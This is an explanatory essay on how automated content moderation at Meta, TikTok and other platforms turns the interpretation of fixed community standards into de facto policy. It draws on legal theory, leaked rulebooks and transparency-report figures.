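# Automated content moderation as policymaking through rule interpretation

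## How does a post get from a written rule to a removal?

Content moderation is the work of deciding which of the things people post online stay up, which come down and which become harder to find. Social media companies do it by rule. Each large company publishes its community standards, the rules about what users may post, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its own the Community Standards. For most posts, no employee ever holds the post up against the rule. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, machines now make most moderation decisions. (The Oversight Board is the body Meta created and funds to review its content decisions and recommend policy changes.)

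In one of the Board's earliest cases, Instagram's software removed a post that the written rules allowed. A user had posted a picture to teach people the symptoms of breast cancer. It was pink, in line with a campaign popular in Brazil, with the words "Breast Cancer" at the top in Portuguese and eight photographs of symptoms. Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. Meta's Community Standards generally prohibit such images, but they make an exception for educational or medical purposes, including breast cancer awareness.

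### What is written down

Several layers of text lie behind a removal like that. Meta's *Policies* uses the same layout for every subject, from hateful conduct to spam. Each section starts with a "policy rationale" that gives the aims of the rule. The specific lines come next. They list what users may not post, and then the harder categories, such as content that Meta needs more information or context to act on, content it allows behind a warning screen, and content it shows only to adults.

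Exceptions can be written into those lines, as the one for breast cancer is, or made separately. For example, Meta's approach to newsworthy content allows the company to leave up a post that breaks a rule if it judges that the public interest in seeing the post outweighs the harm.

Published policies may lack the detail needed to treat less clear-cut cases consistently, according to *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom that draws on two years of discussions with six services, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. Some companies therefore write longer internal instructions, called enforcement guidance, with more definitions, exceptions and examples, sometimes specific to one country's law or culture. They may never publish this guidance, so a user can read the community standards and still not have seen the text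 that decides the case.

### What happens to the post

Software usually screens a post before anyone reads it. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which European Union law requires the company to publish, describes three kinds of automation, including rate limits and matching. Rate limits cap how fast an account can act, which stops bots. Matching compares an upload with a match bank, a store of content already judged. If the upload is identical or nearly identical to something Meta has already found in violation, Meta typically removes it.

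The third kind is artificial intelligence, which for years has mostly meant classifiers. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. The company picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Keller (2022) points out in *Automated Content Moderation* that a classifier's performance depends heavily on trade-offs the platform makes while designing and deploying it. The score therefore already reflects the company's choices. Depending on the result, Meta's system leaves the post alone, demotes it, removes it or queues it for human review. In the breast cancer case, a classifier trained to find nudity in photographs detected it, and the words at the top, which pointed to the exception, did not change the outcome.

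Meta has recently added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to handle reviews that people used to do. One way to use such a model, called policy-as-prompt moderation, is to give it the text of a rule and ask it to judge a post by that text.

According to Ofcom, human moderators usually review only posts that a classifier has flagged or someone has reported, and a suspect post may stay visible until they reach it. At Meta, software also orders the review queue by how severe a post is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. The reviewer records which policy the post violates, and that record is used to train the classifiers. Harder cases may go to specialised staff for guidance. In the first half of 2025, Meta still had people review every formal notice under EU law alleging that something on Facebook was illegal, except for duplicate notices, where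 it reused the first decision.

Users can then appeal a removal. In those six months, Facebook users in the EU filed about 2.25 million complaints over removed posts, and Meta restored about 786,000 posts. The two counts do not correspond exactly because some restorations resulted from complaints filed in an earlier period. The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide. A user whose complaint is rejected may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, which takes a small number of cases.

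The breast cancer picture reached that stage. The Oversight Board advised Meta to improve how its software handles images with text over them, and Meta deployed changes in July 2021. During 30 days in early 2023, those changes sent to human review an additional 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. The changes were to the software, since the Community Standards already contained the exception those posts needed.

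### Outcomes other than removal

Platforms can also act on a post without removing it. They can demote (down-rank) it so that it appears less often in feeds and recommendations, attach a label or warning screen, limit it to adults, or stop its author from earning money on it. They also penalise accounts. A removal can count as a strike, and strikes add up to posting restrictions or a disabled account. The Oversight Board worries that automated removals happen so fast that a user can collect several wrong ones before anyone reviews them.

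Meta also demotes posts and terminates accounts in large numbers. In the EU in the first half of 2025, it removed 26,177 Facebook posts as violent and graphic content and automatically demoted 284,781 in the same category. Meta says a demotion does not indicate a violation of the Community Standards. It also terminated 108.7 million Facebook accounts, nearly all under its account integrity rules, compared with 23.8 million posts removed. Ofcom found that companies publish less about demotion and similar measures than about the rules for removal, so the published rules are less detailed for decisions that software makes almost entirely on its own.

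### How much of it is automatic

How a post gets removed depends heavily on the rule. The table gives Meta's figures for unpaid Facebook posts in the EU from January to June 2025, with shares calculated from Meta's counts.

| Rule | Posts removed | Share removed by automation |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,211 | 71% |
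| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |
| All rules, including others | 23,800,120 | 81% |

The 81% at the bottom mostly reflects spam, and without spam the share falls to about 66%. People still made most removals for bullying and threats, where the decision depends heavily on who is talking to whom and whether they mean it. "Automation" here includes rate limits and matching as well as AI, and Meta does not separate them, so removing a copy of a picture that a person once judged can count as an automated removal.

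TikTok automates a higher share of its removals. It reported removing about 112 million items in the EU from July to December 2025, and Global Dating Insights says its systems acted on 93.8% of them without human review. That count covers videos, live streams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments. Worldwide, TikTok removed 184.0 million videos in the first three months of 2026, according to IT-Online. Automated technology detected and took down 178.0 million of them, or about 97%. TikTok later reinstated 8.8 million.

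Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a company that removes or restricts a post must give the user a statement of reasons, and platforms file these statements in a public database. In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements over 180 days from 367 platforms, 43% of them fully automated. These figures are a poor measure of speech moderation. Kieran Maynard, who publishes analyses of the data, found that Google Shopping alone files the large majority of all statements, almost all of them about delisted products.

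Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined only the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, which filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none, yet it recorded handling nearly every item on the day the user created it, which the researchers consider implausible. X files statements only about illegal content, so its entries omit the enforcement of its own rules. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, although Meta's own reports for the same months show extensive automation.

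When Trujillo and colleagues counted "partially automated" decisions as automated, most of the gap between Facebook's two sets of numbers disappeared, so Meta is presumably labelling the same removals differently in each. The gap remained for Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn, which still reported far more automation in their own documents than in the database. Differences between platforms in "share automated" therefore reflect, to a considerable extent, how each platform reports its decisions.

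A newer figure for Meta has a different denominator. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, relaying the Financial Times in June 2026, says language models handle roughly half of the review requests that used to go to people, and that Meta plans to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, also says AI does half of the company's content review, citing the news site Axios. If The Decoder's description is right, this half comes out of the human share and adds to the removals that were already automatic. Social Media Today reports, from the company's filing on the first half of 2026, that Meta's count of moderators for the EU has dropped from about 7,700 to about 5,900. The low percentages for bullying and threats in the table have very likely risen since.

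All of these figures leave out the most common decision, which is to do nothing. TikTok's removals in early 2026 came to about 0.5% of uploads. Software checked many of the remaining posts and let them pass, but no statement of reasons records those decisions. Some of those posts broke the rules, and leaving them up is under-enforcement. Meta does publish a measure of over-enforcement, which is acting on posts that the rules allow. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so by the company's own estimate about one in eleven actions on Facebook was a mistake.

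### Same rules, new enforcer

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years to transform how it enforces its rules. The Community Standards are not changing, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026): "The only thing changing is the way we enforce these policies." People will still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Before a new system makes real decisions, Meta compares the system's judgments with those of its most experienced reviewers, and it deploys the system only if it consistently outperforms the current methods.

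This claim makes sense for some rules. A speed limit of 50 is the same limit whether a police officer or a camera enforces it, and a better camera only means fewer wrong tickets. If the Community Standards work the same way, a new enforcer can only change the number of errors, and the breast cancer removal was a plain error.

In March, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company's estimate of how often Instagram users see forbidden nudity had risen in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers label the samples behind the estimate. It did not mention any change to the nudity rule. The training may have corrected reviewers who had been missing violations, or it may have taught them a somewhat broader reading of the rule, and the published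 figures fit both explanations.

(The same post also announced a policy change of the ordinary sort, a new definition of "Violence Inducing Entities". Meta evidently knows how to announce a change of text when it makes one.)

*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish report on platform transparency, describes a larger change the year before. It cites a 2026 study by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. This drop is less informative because Meta had changed both its policies and its approach to moderation, and the figure doesn't separate their effects.

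When the text of a rule permits more than one reading, whoever applies it has interpretive discretion, the freedom to choose between those readings. If one choice then governs a whole class of posts, the result is policymaking by interpretation, because what users are allowed to post changes while the text stays the same. At least one Meta employee seems to think human reviewers had been doing some of this. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays the employee's complaint to the Guardian that the company was gutting the human reviewers it needs for "nuanced decisions and policy decisions". Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same set of rules, and that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do. Whether that reply answers the complaint depends on whether the enforcer can change without changing the policy.

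## Why does applying a fixed rule to a new post make policy?

Enforcing rules about speech takes more interpretation than enforcing a speed limit with a camera, which takes very little. The usual explanation of why starts with an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), in which a law forbids people to take a vehicle into the park. The law plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it also keeps out bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes.

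Hart held that a general word such as "vehicle" needs some standard examples that nobody doubts, or people could not use it to communicate. These examples make up its core of settled meaning. He called the debatable cases, which share some features with the standard examples but lack others, the penumbra. Legal writers say that rules with a penumbra have open texture, a term from Hart's later work. Careful drafting can shrink the penumbra but can't remove it, because people keep inventing things the drafter never saw.

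In the penumbra, Hart argued, nobody can deduce the answer from the rule. If roller skates are vehicles, it follows that the law forbids them, but logic does not settle whether they are vehicles. Someone has to decide, and "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". (By "classifier" he meant a judge or an official. The word has since become the name of the software.)

Applying a rule mechanically still involves a choice. Suppose a judge enforcing a ban on vehicles in a park takes three features of an ordinary car, that it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself, and treats them as the definition of a vehicle. According to Hart, this judge must keep out an electric toy car and let in a bicycle. Each decision is now automatic, but the judge chose the three features, and the word "vehicle" would have allowed others.

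Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the same law review that year, rejected Hart's idea of a core of easy cases that words alone can settle. His example was a military truck, in perfect working order, that people want to put in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but as Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller denied that anyone could know whether the rule covers it without asking what the rule is for.

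The breast cancer picture that Instagram removed would have been a case like Fuller's truck if Meta had not written an exception for it. The words of a ban on nudity clearly apply to uncovered nipples, but removing them from a health campaign seems to serve no purpose of the ban. If Fuller was right, rules leave more cases open than Hart supposed. Hart's more modest claim that some cases are open is enough for the argument about moderation.

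### From a decision to a policy

Small decisions, such as a ruling on one pair of roller skates, can add up to a policy. The political scientist Michael Lipsky explained how in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He studied police officers, teachers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over what those citizens get. They are trained to respond to each person's situation, but they have too many cases, so they learn to sort cases into types and handle each type the same way. Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

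He used welfare offices as an example. He was persuaded that the way they administer welfare reduces the number of people who seek it, even though workers don't usually tell anyone not to apply. Someone who read only the regulations would miss this. A content reviewer with a long queue is in a similar position but never meets the user, and leaked rulebooks show that companies have tried to narrow reviewers' choices with long instructions.

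Lipsky also wrote that society was not prepared to abandon such decisions to machines. By then the Dutch office for student grants was well on its way to doing so. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how officials there worked before automation. Officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. Later, decisions were fully automated, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

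That ended refusals based on cars, which is a real gain in fairness, but Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who design the system, who must decide how to define vague terms and turn a statute into a decision tree. The grants office, for instance, built one reading of the rules on travel expenses into its software, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. The designers' reading applied to every student in the system, whereas an official who misread the rules would have affected only the students at one counter.

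Their other case is speeding, and it complicates the comparison with a camera. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let the driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. Under the automated system that followed, a given excess over the limit brought a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. The number on the sign could stay the same while drivers faced a different regime. (The camera can't take all the credit, because the Netherlands also moved these offences from criminal to administrative law.)

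Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that handle thousands of cases under a legal framework, and they thought laws with an if/then structure were the easiest to automate. They left open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. Speech rules don't fit this account neatly, because many have an if/then form but depend on judgments about meaning and intent. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later included organisations that use data science to optimise how they intervene, and still classed them as system-level bureaucracies. The work of these organisations is closer to what a platform does.

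A designer may also change a rule without noticing. In *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron gathers cases of this from American government agencies and argues that programmers routinely alter the substance of rules when they translate them into code. Programming languages have smaller vocabularies than human ones, programmers seldom know the policy field, and yes-or-no questions are easier to code than weighing factors. Food stamp law, for example, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

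Between September 2004 and April 2007, code writers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. The system issued hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Citron concludes that such distorted rules "effectively constitute new policy", made by people who had no authority to make it and did not know they were doing so. The objection below gives a reason to doubt that "policy" is the right word for the Colorado rules.

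### Why longer rules do not close the gap

An obvious remedy is to write more precise rules. Legal theorists distinguish rules, which decide the outcome in advance, from standards, which leave the decision to whoever judges the conduct afterwards. In the stock example, "Do not exceed 50 miles an hour" is a rule and "Do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. Rules are more predictable and leave a biased official less discretion, but standards handle unforeseen cases better. Most real provisions fall somewhere in between.

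Platforms have moved towards rules, though unevenly. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) found that Facebook's hate speech section grew from about 50 words in 2011 to about 300 in May 2018 and 1,600 at the end of 2024. Meta then cut it to roughly 1,300 in early 2025. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compared the published rules of 13 platforms in February 2021 and found 23,110 words at Twitter, 12,960 at Facebook and 180 at the messaging service Signal. Short texts sometimes mean that a platform forbids little. In other cases, such as TikTok's and Pinterest's broad bans on misinformation at the time, they leave more for the enforcer to decide.

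The longer text does settle some questions. In 2011, Facebook told users not to "single out individuals" by race, religion and so on, but didn't explain what that included. The current text defines a slur, gives examples of forbidden comparisons and lists exceptions. One exception covers people who repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, or who use it about themselves in an empowering way. Meta allows this when the speaker's intention is clear, but "may remove content" when it is unclear.

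A reviewer no longer has to ask whether quoting a slur can ever be acceptable, but must still decide whether this speaker's intention is clear, and Meta has not defined "clear". The drafter made some of the choices by writing the exception, and the enforcer still makes the rest, now by judging the facts. Keydar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kathleen Sullivan, who observed that the key move under a rule is to describe the facts so that they fit the preferred category.

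Citron advises agencies not to automate decisions that involve such judgments. When a legal text provides that an official "may" do something, she takes this as a sign that automation is inappropriate. Meta's slur exception also contains the word "may." A company can ignore advice meant for public agencies, but software that handles these posts has to do something definite with each one. Somebody has therefore decided whether "may" becomes "does" or "does not" for whole groups of cases, even if only by picking a threshold.

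Citron wrote in 2008 about software that fixes the outcome for each set of facts in advance, and concluded that automating a policy means governing by rules. Keydar and colleagues argue, however, that a language model's enforcement resembles applying a standard even when the written policy is a detailed rule, because the model weighs context in ways the drafter never specified. Drafters at Meta spent over a decade taking discretion away from reviewers, and if this argument is right, some of that discretion has now gone to the model.

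### A test for when a reading becomes policy

None of these writers offers a criterion for the point at which a reading of a platform's rule has become policy. The following test is this reference's own, put together from their arguments. An interpretation works as policy when:

1. the text of the rule permits more than one outcome;
2. the choice between those outcomes governs a class of posts;
3. the choice persists; and
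4. the rule's author did not make it.

Hart's point is that a rule needs interpretation only if its text is open. The conditions about class and persistence come from Lipsky's account of routines. The condition about authorship separates policymaking by interpretation from ordinary policymaking, in which the people responsible for a rule rewrite it.

Suppose a platform bans "praise" of any group on its list of terrorist organisations. One such group captures a town, and a newspaper posts a report in which the group's spokesman boasts that its fighters have fed the hungry and made the streets safe. The newspaper adds no comment of its own. Whether the post breaks the rule depends on whether "praise" means approving words anywhere in a post or approval by whoever posts it.

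A reviewer removes the news report quoting the group, and the next day a colleague leaves a similar one up. The two have read the word "praise" differently, but their disagreement is not yet a policy. Then the contractors who label training examples for the platform's classifier find a few thousand of these posts and, needing a consistent answer, agree to label quotations as praise. The classifier learns the pattern, and news reports that quote the group now come down wherever the platform operates. Six months later, editors have learned to paraphrase. The policy team had supporters of the group in mind when it wrote the word "praise" and has never discussed quotation.

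All four conditions hold. Users are banned from quoting the group's boasts, though nobody responsible for the rules ever adopted that ban. If the contractors had labelled quotations as harmless, that would have been policy too, because the group could then have reached the public through any news page willing to repeat its statements.

Small changes to the example would change the conclusion. If the policy team had told the contractors to treat quotations as praise, the rule's author would have been writing the rule, perhaps secretly and perhaps unwisely. If a faulty update had caused the removals for an afternoon, the choice would not have lasted. And if the classifier had removed match reports about a football club that shares the group's name, no reading of "praise" would support the removals, however long they continued.

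The test itself has borderline cases. It doesn't specify how many posts make a class or how many days count as persistence, and an afternoon on the eve of an election could matter more than a quiet month. "The rule's author" is also a simplification, because inside a large company the people who draft rules, write enforcement guidance and train models report to the same chief executive.

### The objection that these are only errors

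A defender of the platforms can accept the facts so far and still deny that applying a rule makes policy. On this view, a rule means what its words mean, so a clerk who misreads it has made a mistake and hasn't changed the rule, even if the misreading is repeated ten thousand times. Users who appeal a removal seem to agree, since most of them are asking for the existing policy to be applied correctly.

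Hart supports much of this. He insisted that the settled core of a rule is law and that, even if there are borderlines, "there must first be lines". If every application of a rule remade it, it would make no sense to say that a rule controls decisions or to complain that a platform had broken its own rules.

The company also has control that legislatures lack, because it both writes the rule and owns the software that applies it. It can retrain the classifier, move the threshold or restore the posts without asking a court or a parliament. Any discretion the software has lasts only until the company notices, so it looks more like a malfunction than like power. Meta's public language fits this view. In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the company had been "over-enforcing our rules", which implies that the rules have a correct level of enforcement.

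The objection could extend even to the disputed cases. Perhaps a rule's purpose settles what its words leave open, so that a reading that defeats the purpose is a mistake there too. Hart knew this position, on which the rule already contains the right answer and the judge only draws it out. He chose not to describe it that way because he thought it clearer to admit that laws are incomplete and that people complete them by looking to social aims.

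The defender is right that clear mistakes are not policy. The breast cancer removal contradicted a written exception. Colorado's limits for cancer patients contradicted the law, so they fail the first condition of the test, even though they governed a class of people and lasted for years. Citron calls such distortions policy, and their victims would have noticed no difference between an error and a policy. But the law had already settled the question, and the remedy was to make the software follow it. The limits were a lasting error, though no less harmful for being one.

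The invented news report is different because the contractors had no settled answer to miss. The rule's purpose does not provide one, at least if the platform wants both to deny terrorists publicity and to let people follow the news. Suppose the policy team finds out, dislikes the removals and orders the classifier retrained. The team would be making a policy decision, some months late, by replacing one permissible reading of the rule with another, even if it described the change as fixing an error.

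Even though the company can reverse a reading of its rule, the reading has force until it does. Similarly, people have to obey a court's interpretation of a statute until the legislature overturns it. The company also can't reverse a reading unless somebody notices the problem. Colorado's officials were under pressure from newspapers and a lawsuit, yet programmers still took a long time to fix some of the invalid rules, and years to fix one of them. Citron suspects that the rules might have stayed hidden if the failure had been less spectacular. A platform can probably act faster than Colorado did, but people are much less likely to notice posts removed under a plausible reading of "praise" than cancer patients without insurance.

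The defender's point about control matters once the company knows how the classifier treats quotations. If the policy team learns of this and doesn't change it, the team has in effect adopted the classifier's reading, and the authorship condition no longer clearly holds. The policy still exists, but responsibility for it has moved up to the policy team.

Researchers can measure how often a moderation system makes a choice rather than a mistake. The most direct evidence comes from giving the rule and the post to several careful readers who don't know the outcome. If they agree that the text forbids what the system did, the system made a mistake. If they split, or say that the text would have supported either decision, it made a choice. A consistent pattern of removals shows that something governs a class of posts, but it is weaker evidence of choice because a systematic mistake produces the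 same pattern, as Colorado's did.

What a company does after a challenge is also informative. In the breast cancer case Meta pointed its software at an exception that already existed. When a company has to write a new definition before it can say which decision was right, the old text had probably left the matter open. Facebook came close to admitting as much in 2015, when it published a longer version of its Community Standards. Monika Bickert, who managed its global policies, explained that the company was not changing any of them and was "just trying to explain what we do more clearly". If so, the shorter text had not contained the whole policy. (Facebook's own staff may have written the missing part as internal guidance, in which case it would fail the authorship condition.)

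Outsiders also need records of automated decisions. Citron found that people who lost benefits in Colorado could not easily tell whether the system had applied the wrong rule or used the wrong facts, because it kept no record of how it reached its decisions. She proposed that automated systems log the facts and the actual rule behind every small decision. For the news report, such a log would show whether the software had misclassified the newspaper as a supporter of the group or had treated every quotation as praise.

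## Who decided what the rules meant when people did the reviewing?

Bickert's 2015 remark was accurate but incomplete. Facebook (now Meta) had an internal rulebook before it published any Community Standards, and its staff based the public text partly on that rulebook. The rulebook had grown out of what reviewers were already doing when they had hardly any written rules to apply.

In 2008, Facebook's rules for reviewers fitted on one page. *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) describes a list of things to remove, such as nudity and Hitler, ending with an instruction to take down anything else that made the reviewer uncomfortable. Charlotte Willner, who reviewed posts at the time, recalled that this instruction was most of her training. Many reviewers were recent graduates living around San Francisco and most users were American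 students, so they probably agreed fairly well about what was uncomfortable. Reviewers used that shared feeling as the policy for everything the list left out. This meets the four conditions of the test for policymaking by interpretation about as clearly as anything in Facebook's history, because the drafters had left the choice to the reviewers.

Her husband, Dave Willner, then began replacing the page. He worked out the logic behind the existing list, added what he had learned from reviewing, and in 2009 wrote a first draft of about 15,000 words. He thought that forty reviewers told to delete racist speech would disagree about what was racist, so he wanted rules about things a reviewer could see. In his example, you can't tell people to delete photos of ugly clothes, but you can tell them to delete photos of orange hats.

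Someone still has to choose the visible signs that reviewers use to apply a rule. Bullying, for instance, usually involves a difference in power and a history between two people, and a reviewer can see neither. Jud Hoffman, who was Willner's boss, recalled that the team decided to remove a post if the person reporting it said it was about them, disliked it and was not a public figure. In practice, this made a private person's complaint the definition of bullying. Hoffman was sure that some users exploited this, and he did not know whether it had been the right decision.

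When Facebook began sending review work abroad, some of the old approach survived in the new rules. In a Harvard talk reproduced in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024), Willner described the first attempt to outsource nudity decisions to India. The instructions listed specific things to remove, then told reviewers to take down anything else that was sexually explicit. The reviewers immediately started removing photographs of people kissing and holding hands. Headquarters noticed the spike in removals within a day or two, so this reading hardly had time to become a policy. But the reviewers had followed an open instruction in good faith, and Facebook worked out what it meant by "sexually explicit" only after seeing what they removed.

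### Instructions that users could not read

Most of what outsiders know about the later rulebooks comes from leaks. In May 2017, The Guardian's *Facebook’s secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence* drew on more than 100 leaked training manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. The Independent reported from the same leak that reviewers were to delete "someone shoot Trump" but leave up "let's go beat up fat kids". An older leaked manual, which classed threats against heads of state as credible, helps explain the difference. For most other people, a threat counted as credible if it gave three of four details: time, place, method and a specific target.

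A month later, Angwin and Grassegger published a training slide in which Facebook asked which of three groups it protected from hate speech: female drivers, black children or white men. The answer was white men. Facebook protected people on the basis of traits such as race and sex, but a group that combined a protected trait with an unprotected one, such as age or occupation, lost most of that protection. Under this rule, reviewers left up a congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims but removed an activist's statement that all white people are racist.

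Facebook could just as easily have read a ban on attacking people for their race to protect black children, who are attacked for their race. According to a person familiar with the decision, it chose the narrower reading because some subgroups, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive, and because its default was to allow speech. The activist could not have looked this rule up. The company has since publicly reversed part of it. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the current version of the rule, treats age as a protected trait when a post mentions it together with another protected trait.

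The largest leak came in December 2018, when an employee gave more than 1,400 pages to the press. The New York Times' *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* describes several dozen employees, mostly young engineers and lawyers, who met every other Tuesday to agree on rules and then sent them to thousands of reviewers. There was no master file, the hate speech guidance alone ran to about 200 pages, and some exceptions arrived by email. In June 2018, for example, Facebook told reviewers to allow normally banned praise of the Taliban if it mentioned the group's decision to enter a ceasefire.

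Most of this was ordinary policymaking under the test's authorship condition, though the company did not make it public, because the people who made the rules also wrote the guidance or at least approved it. It is less clear that they wrote or approved some of the mistaken guidance. Facebook had banned positive mentions of Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group in Myanmar, and employees cited the ban as proof of the company's competence. But its guidance for Myanmar still instructed reviewers to leave up posts supporting the group, and Facebook corrected this only after The New York Times asked about it.

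According to Reuters' *Facebook 'lost' important rule on dangerous individuals for three years* (2021), Facebook also misplaced guidance on an exemption from its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. The loss came to light through an Instagram post that encouraged people to discuss the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Facebook had removed the post, and the Oversight Board reversed the removal. Like Colorado's invented benefit limits, this was an error, because Facebook had already decided the question and then lost its answer. It still held users whose posts it removed during those three years to a stricter rule than the one it had made.

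### Why the guidance left so little to judgment

Facebook reviewers told The New York Times that they felt pressure to review about a thousand items a day, with eight to ten seconds for each post and longer for videos. Facebook said they had ample time and no quotas. Many reviewers worked for outside contractors, had come from call centres and left after a few months. A company with such high turnover can't rely on reviewers' experience, but yes-or-no rules at least give new reviewers in Manila and Dublin a chance of reaching the same answer.

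In the mid-2010s, Facebook's front-line reviewers decided most reports, and harder cases went to more senior staff. Supervisors took urgent reports, such as threats and possible suicides, and lawyers and policy staff at headquarters were the next level up. Facebook often gave the same post to several front-line reviewers, and if they disagreed, a supervisor decided. Past cases reached reviewers as new rules, exceptions and examples in the next version of the manual. Reviewers did not treat earlier decisions as precedents in the way a common-law judge would.

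Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made some decisions himself. Donald Trump's posts proposing to ban Muslim immigration broke the company's written policy against calls to exclude a protected group, according to documents that Angwin and Grassegger reviewed. Zuckerberg ordered an exemption for them.

This arrangement depends on front-line reviewers recognising a hard case and having a reason to report it. One reviewer told The New York Times that they had few ways to tell Facebook about holes in the rules and little incentive to try. Another described an office where reviewers approved any post that nobody present could read. Facebook said this would break its rules and blamed middle managers at the contractors. If the account is right, those managers had made a policy for whole languages, of the kind Lipsky found in welfare offices. They were not interpreting Facebook's rules,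 though, because a ban on incitement cannot be read as exempting incitement in Sinhala.

People also can't remember very detailed guidance. Willner put the usable length of a content policy at perhaps five or six pages. He said reviewers read the rules, use them a few times, and then work from a rough mental version that keeps them out of trouble with their boss. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) likewise describes reviewers who must memorise complex, frequently changing policies and apply them in seconds. The 200 pages on hate speech therefore took less discretion away from reviewers than their length suggests, because each reviewer had to decide, probably without noticing, which parts to remember. Brian Fishman, who worked on counterterrorism for Facebook, thought the company should consider leaving more decisions to reviewers, since they may understand local politics better.

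### How often reviewers agreed

Willner said in his Harvard talk that when Facebook was preparing a database of known images of child sexual abuse, it asked 12 full-time employees to sort material into what the company should and should not report to the American clearinghouse for such cases. All 12 had been doing this work for a year. They sorted the same material without talking to each other and agreed about 40% of the time. Willner added that agreement was lower on most other subjects.

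The 40% figure presumably means that all 12 employees gave the same answer on about 40% of the images. It can't be the average agreement between pairs, because when 12 people sort images into two piles, pairs must agree at least 45% of the time on average, even if every image splits the group six to six. All 12 could agree on about 40% of the images even if each employee gave the usual answer about 93% of the time, assuming that they erred independently and that all the images were equally hard. Neither assumption is realistic, but the calculation shows that the figure is compatible with fairly careful individual work.

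Willner was also recalling the exercise more than a decade later, in a talk arguing that language models could do this job better than people, and he didn't say how many images it included. Still, the staff were experienced, and one would expect them to agree almost unanimously on this subject. If they split on more than half of the images, a contractor with eight seconds to decide whether a post is ironic is unlikely to do better.

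Training can help people interpret rules consistently. In experiments that the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues published in 2016, judges of different political leanings largely agreed on legal problems designed to provoke political bias. Lawyers agreed somewhat less, and law students divided along political lines. But judges have years of practice, whereas Willner, who later worked on policy at Airbnb, estimated that people stayed in its outsourced safety teams for about nine months on average.

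Facebook did check for consistency. Bickert said in 2017 that the company audited every reviewer's work each week. Such an audit can show whether a reviewer follows headquarters' reading of a rule, but not whether the rule's text requires that reading.

### The rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rule and renamed it "hateful conduct". According to Schneider's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (2025), the company deleted a statement that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion. It also added permissions, including one for allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta stopped forbidding users to say that they hate or dislike a protected group, and it moved comparisons to filth out of the most serious category of attack. These changes were open policymaking in the sense that anyone could compare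 the old text with the new.

Within days, two leaks showed how Meta was telling its staff to apply the new text. The old text gave calling transgender people "it" as an example of dehumanising speech. Meta deleted the example but kept the ban on dehumanising speech, so a user could reasonably read the new rule as either allowing or banning such a post. Platformer's *Inside Meta's dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* reported unpublished guidance that listed it as allowed.

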